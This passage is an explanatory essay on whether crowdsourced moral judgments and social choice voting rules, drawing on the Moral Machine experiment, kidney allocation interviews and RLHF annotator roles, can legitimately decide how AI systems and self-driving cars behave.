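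Crowds might also be more accurate than individuals. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and others suggest that combining many people's views can cancel out "idiosyncratic moral mistakes". Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting, shows when this works. Suppose a moral question has a right answer, and each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of finding it. A majority vote then finds it about 98% of the time. But if a common prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

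In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly for using social choice theory to decide how AI systems behave. They expect this to make the systems fairer and better informed, and people more willing to accept them.

These reasons are less compatible than they seem. Seth Baum (2020) points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that a crowd can be accurate only by a standard that doesn't come from the crowd. The fairness argument is attractive because it seems to avoid choosing such a standard. Someone who believes that crash dilemmas have right answers might also prefer to ask the people most likely to know them, rather than everybody.

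### Are the answers people's considered views?

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose who would die, so they could not tell the car to ignore a victim's age or gender. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added that option. Its main study had 2,352 participants in the United States and Britain. Of the participants who had to save either men or women, 87.7% chose women. A separate group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% of them did.

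The words "treat equally" may have appealed to people because they don't mention killing. A second study, with 843 Americans, therefore replaced them with an option saying that the car should decide who to save and who to kill without considering the feature in question. Most people still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), although 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of victims, to one that also considers who the victims are.

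Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in their reply to Bigman and Gray, argue that the wording still matters. The same car can be described as treating children and elderly people equally or as killing them indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Even the rewording in the second study reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

They also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After finishing their dilemmas, users could set a slider for each of the nine factors, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and pedestrians crossing legally remained strong. Equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course. Social status was the only factor on which the slider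 settings clearly contradicted the earlier choices. Users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider.

The sliders aren't conclusive, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's earlier answers, which may have influenced where the user left it. The two methods still give different results for age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. But both suggest that people don't want cars to take status into account, which a program trained on the dilemmas would do.

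Averaging makes this problem worse, because a preference vector can't express the view that a car should ignore a trait. Suppose 90% of people give executives and homeless people the same weight, and 10% give executives slightly more. The average then gives executives slightly more, so whenever two victims differ only in status, the car spares the executive. The 10% decide these cases because equal weights count as indifference, although the 90% may strongly object to a car that considers status at all. The cases don't count as disputed either, because the 90% rank neither outcome above the other.

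Another difficulty is that people don't always make moral judgments by adding up factors. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. The participants discussed which facts about patients should matter, chose between pairs of patients and explained their choices. Half used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a simple weighted sum. For example, someone might care whether a patient has any children but not how many. A linear model can't represent this because it gives each additional child the same weight.

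Many participants also simplified difficult comparisons by ignoring some of the facts. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some judgments. Although 13 thought AI could help allocate kidneys, 17 wanted developers to use it cautiously and with significant human oversight.

A sample of 20 can't show how common any of this is. More flexible models could handle thresholds, and Noothigattu and colleagues say their general method doesn't depend on linear scores. But such models usually need more answers from each person than Moral Machine visitors gave. If a person changed their mind, designers would still have to decide which answers to use, even with an excellent model of that person's answers.

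People's answers to moral dilemmas may not carry over to real situations. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine that people tell a car in a tunnel to swerve into the wall, killing its passenger, rather than hit three pedestrians. In the real tunnel, the car could also scrape along the wall, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. The people who approved of sacrificing the passenger had not considered this option. Crashing head-on into the wall might still do the least harm overall, but Szabo and Modgil argue that the sacrifice is no longer morally required.

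### Is public preference the right authority?

Some critics would object even if the Moral Machine had measured people's considered views perfectly. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, told *Scientific American* that people "suggest some unethical actions such as prioritizing dogs over criminals" (*Survey Polls the World*). Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) titled their letter to *Nature* *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris attacked the premise that designers should program cars according to what the public prefers.

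The philosopher Abby Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), objects to using the trolley problem as the model for these decisions. A visitor to the Moral Machine judges one crash at a time, whereas a car's program is a policy for every crash. A slight preference for saving athletes over overweight people might seem harmless in one imaginary case, but if every car acted on it, overweight people would be less safe whenever they went near a road.

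In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving took the opposite approach from crowdsourcing. Its ninth rule prohibits cars from choosing between victims by personal features such as age or gender. Such a rule is meant to protect the victims, so the case for it doesn't depend on its popularity.

Proportional voting rules protect people who hold unusual views, but not people whose lives the crowd values less. If everyone, including homeless respondents, preferred to save executives over homeless people, no cases would be disputed, and a perfectly proportional rule would sacrifice the homeless person every time.

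Awad and colleagues respond that they are informing policymakers, not replacing them. Knowing what people prefer helps a government anticipate which deaths would outrage the public and turn it against self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues also think it "extremely unlikely" that policymakers would propose discrimination by social status. This is a good defence of the survey, but not of the voting program, which several of the same researchers helped to build.

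The best defence of the program is that the law takes precedence over the crowd's preferences. A rule like Germany's could remove age, gender and status from the preference vectors, leaving the crowd to decide questions such as whether passengers take priority over pedestrians. Critics who mainly fear discrimination could accept that version. The program that Noothigattu and colleagues trained had no such restriction, and its features included whether a victim was homeless or a criminal.

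Some decisions don't need a collective answer. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their own phone to block nude images. Averaging everyone's views would violate that person's autonomy. Conitzer and colleagues similarly suggest building several AI systems for groups that disagree, just as friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up, though they warn that the systems might conflict. Separate systems wouldn't work for a crash, where one person's choice can kill another.

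### Who decides how to count?

Seth Baum's main argument is that designers can't escape ethical decisions by handing them to society:

1. Designers turn to society's views because they think it unfair to impose their own, or because they would rather not make ethical decisions.
2. Society has no single combined view. To produce one, designers must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.
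3. Different decisions can lead an AI to behave very differently.
4. The process can't make these decisions for the designers, because somebody has to make them before it can start. (American women won the vote through a decision by men.)
5. Designers therefore can't avoid ethical decisions. At most, they can reduce how far they impose their own views.

The third premise has plenty of support. Baum discusses whose views count, noting that about a quarter of humanity is under 15 and that a car that learns only from its owner leaves out the views of the people who breathe its pollution. He also discusses measurement, citing a review of 41 studies in which the rates at which people discount the future ranged from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means future benefits count for more than present ones, and an infinite rate means they count for nothing. Measurement is also a problem in surveys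 about self-driving cars. Scientific American describes earlier research in which people said a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally, but they would rather buy one that put its passengers first.

For the choice of voting rule, Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
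| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle, so the rule ignores the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B wins. The same ballots produce a different winner under each of these three well-known rules.

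Baum and Slavkovik reach a similar conclusion by examining how a machine would make a moral decision. It has to work out which considerations matter and how much, decide which options are permissible, and choose one. Each stage can require combining things that conflict. In their example, a program decides whether to remove the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Protecting children counts in favour of removing it, while its historical importance and public availability count in favour of leaving it up. If an option needs two considerations in its favour, only leaving the photograph up is permissible, but if a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible.

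When designers have no agreed moral theory for weighing such considerations, they may ask the public instead. They must then decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent people's answers and which rule to apply, and each of these decisions needs a moral justification. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social choice moves the moral reasoning into these decisions, where it is often harder to see. They don't reject social choice, but they want designers to state their assumptions and let others challenge them.

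They present this as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, but the two sides are fairly close. Conitzer and colleagues also consider it an open question who should give feedback, in what form, and which rule should combine it. In one of their proposals, several people would rank the same AI answers, an explicit voting rule would combine the rankings, and the reward model would learn from the result. Choosing the rule would still be a moral choice, but outsiders could see it and object to it.

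The remaining disagreement is about how much social choice theory can settle. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet a few modest conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator. One condition is that the group's ranking of A and B must not depend on how people rank C. Designers can learn from such results which conditions conflict, but not which one to give up. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of more recent work, describes how researchers use such conditions to find where training methods provably fail. This work is valuable, but people still have to decide which failures matter most.

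Seth Baum's argument shows that designers cannot avoid ethical decisions by aggregating people's views, but it is less convincing as a reason to abandon aggregation. As he acknowledges, designers who program a fixed moral theory also have to decide whether animals and future generations count. Choosing a voting rule at least leaves other people some influence, which they would lose if designers chose every weight themselves.

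In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Baum also warns that someone could change society's values to bias an AI that follows them. Even a strategy-proof rule would not prevent this, because people would be reporting their new values honestly.

### When is a minority's loss an injustice?

The answer depends on why an AI's designers ask for people's judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who evaluate AI answers during training. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence, or hold authority over the system.

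Some annotators save designers time by applying the designers' judgment for them. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions, its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They chose annotators using a rough cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgments. An annotator whose minority view disappears this way hasn't lost any influence they were entitled to. Users might still complain that the product is one-sided, but they would be objecting to the designers' views rather than to how the annotators' votes were combined.

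If annotators' judgments serve as evidence, a majority vote can discard the best of it, because people whom an answer would harm may notice dangers that others miss. Coyne adds that excluding a group from such judgments can wrong its members. If the question is instead what a community finds offensive, a majority verdict misdescribes a divided community, and recording the percentage on each side would be more accurate.

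A minority's loss is most directly an injustice when annotators hold authority, acting as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give designers a reason to comply even if they disagree. Each group can then claim a fair share of that power. But losing a vote is not always unfair, and Coyne notes that majority rule seems more legitimate when people vote on many issues and the losers have other chances to win. By that standard, Feffer and colleagues' result for strategic answers is much more troubling than their result for honest ones. A 25% minority that wins 20.5% of disputes when people answer honestly has a modest complaint about the rule, while a minority that never wins when they answer strategically has little reason to accept the system.

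Moral Machine visitors don't clearly have the authority to decide what an AI does. Coyne thinks annotators can gain this authority if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by their judgments. But the Moral Machine visitors selected themselves. A proportional rule would divide power fairly among them, but it wouldn't give them a right to decide for everyone else.

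Coyne recommends different roles for different questions. Designers can choose a chatbot's tone, and annotators can provide evidence about whether its medical advice is accurate. Annotators should have authority over whether it takes sides on a political controversy. Coyne also warns that a company might advertise public input while keeping control, which would make it appear to share responsibility for harms when it is still fully responsible.

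### Would discussion help?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton recommend deliberation alongside voting. In a discussion, people can explain their reasons, object to the question or suggest an option that a survey left out. Szabo and Modgil also propose structured dialogue, to collect more of people's moral reasoning than a choice between two outcomes reveals. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing participants with the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies.

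The evidence that discussion would improve the result is indirect. Four people changed their opinions in the kidney interviews, so talking can affect moral judgments. But they spoke to an interviewer rather than to people who disagreed with them, and a changed opinion isn't necessarily a better one. Seth Baum doubts that groups generally reason better than individuals, because groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members. He points out that philosophers working largely alone produced much of the best moral thought.

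People who still disagree after a discussion need a rule for deciding, but the discussion can change how that rule treats them. Under honest averaging, the minority would win a larger share of disputes if discussion brought the two groups' views closer together, and a smaller share if it drove them apart. Closer views don't always leave the minority better off, though, because its members may simply have given in to pressure.
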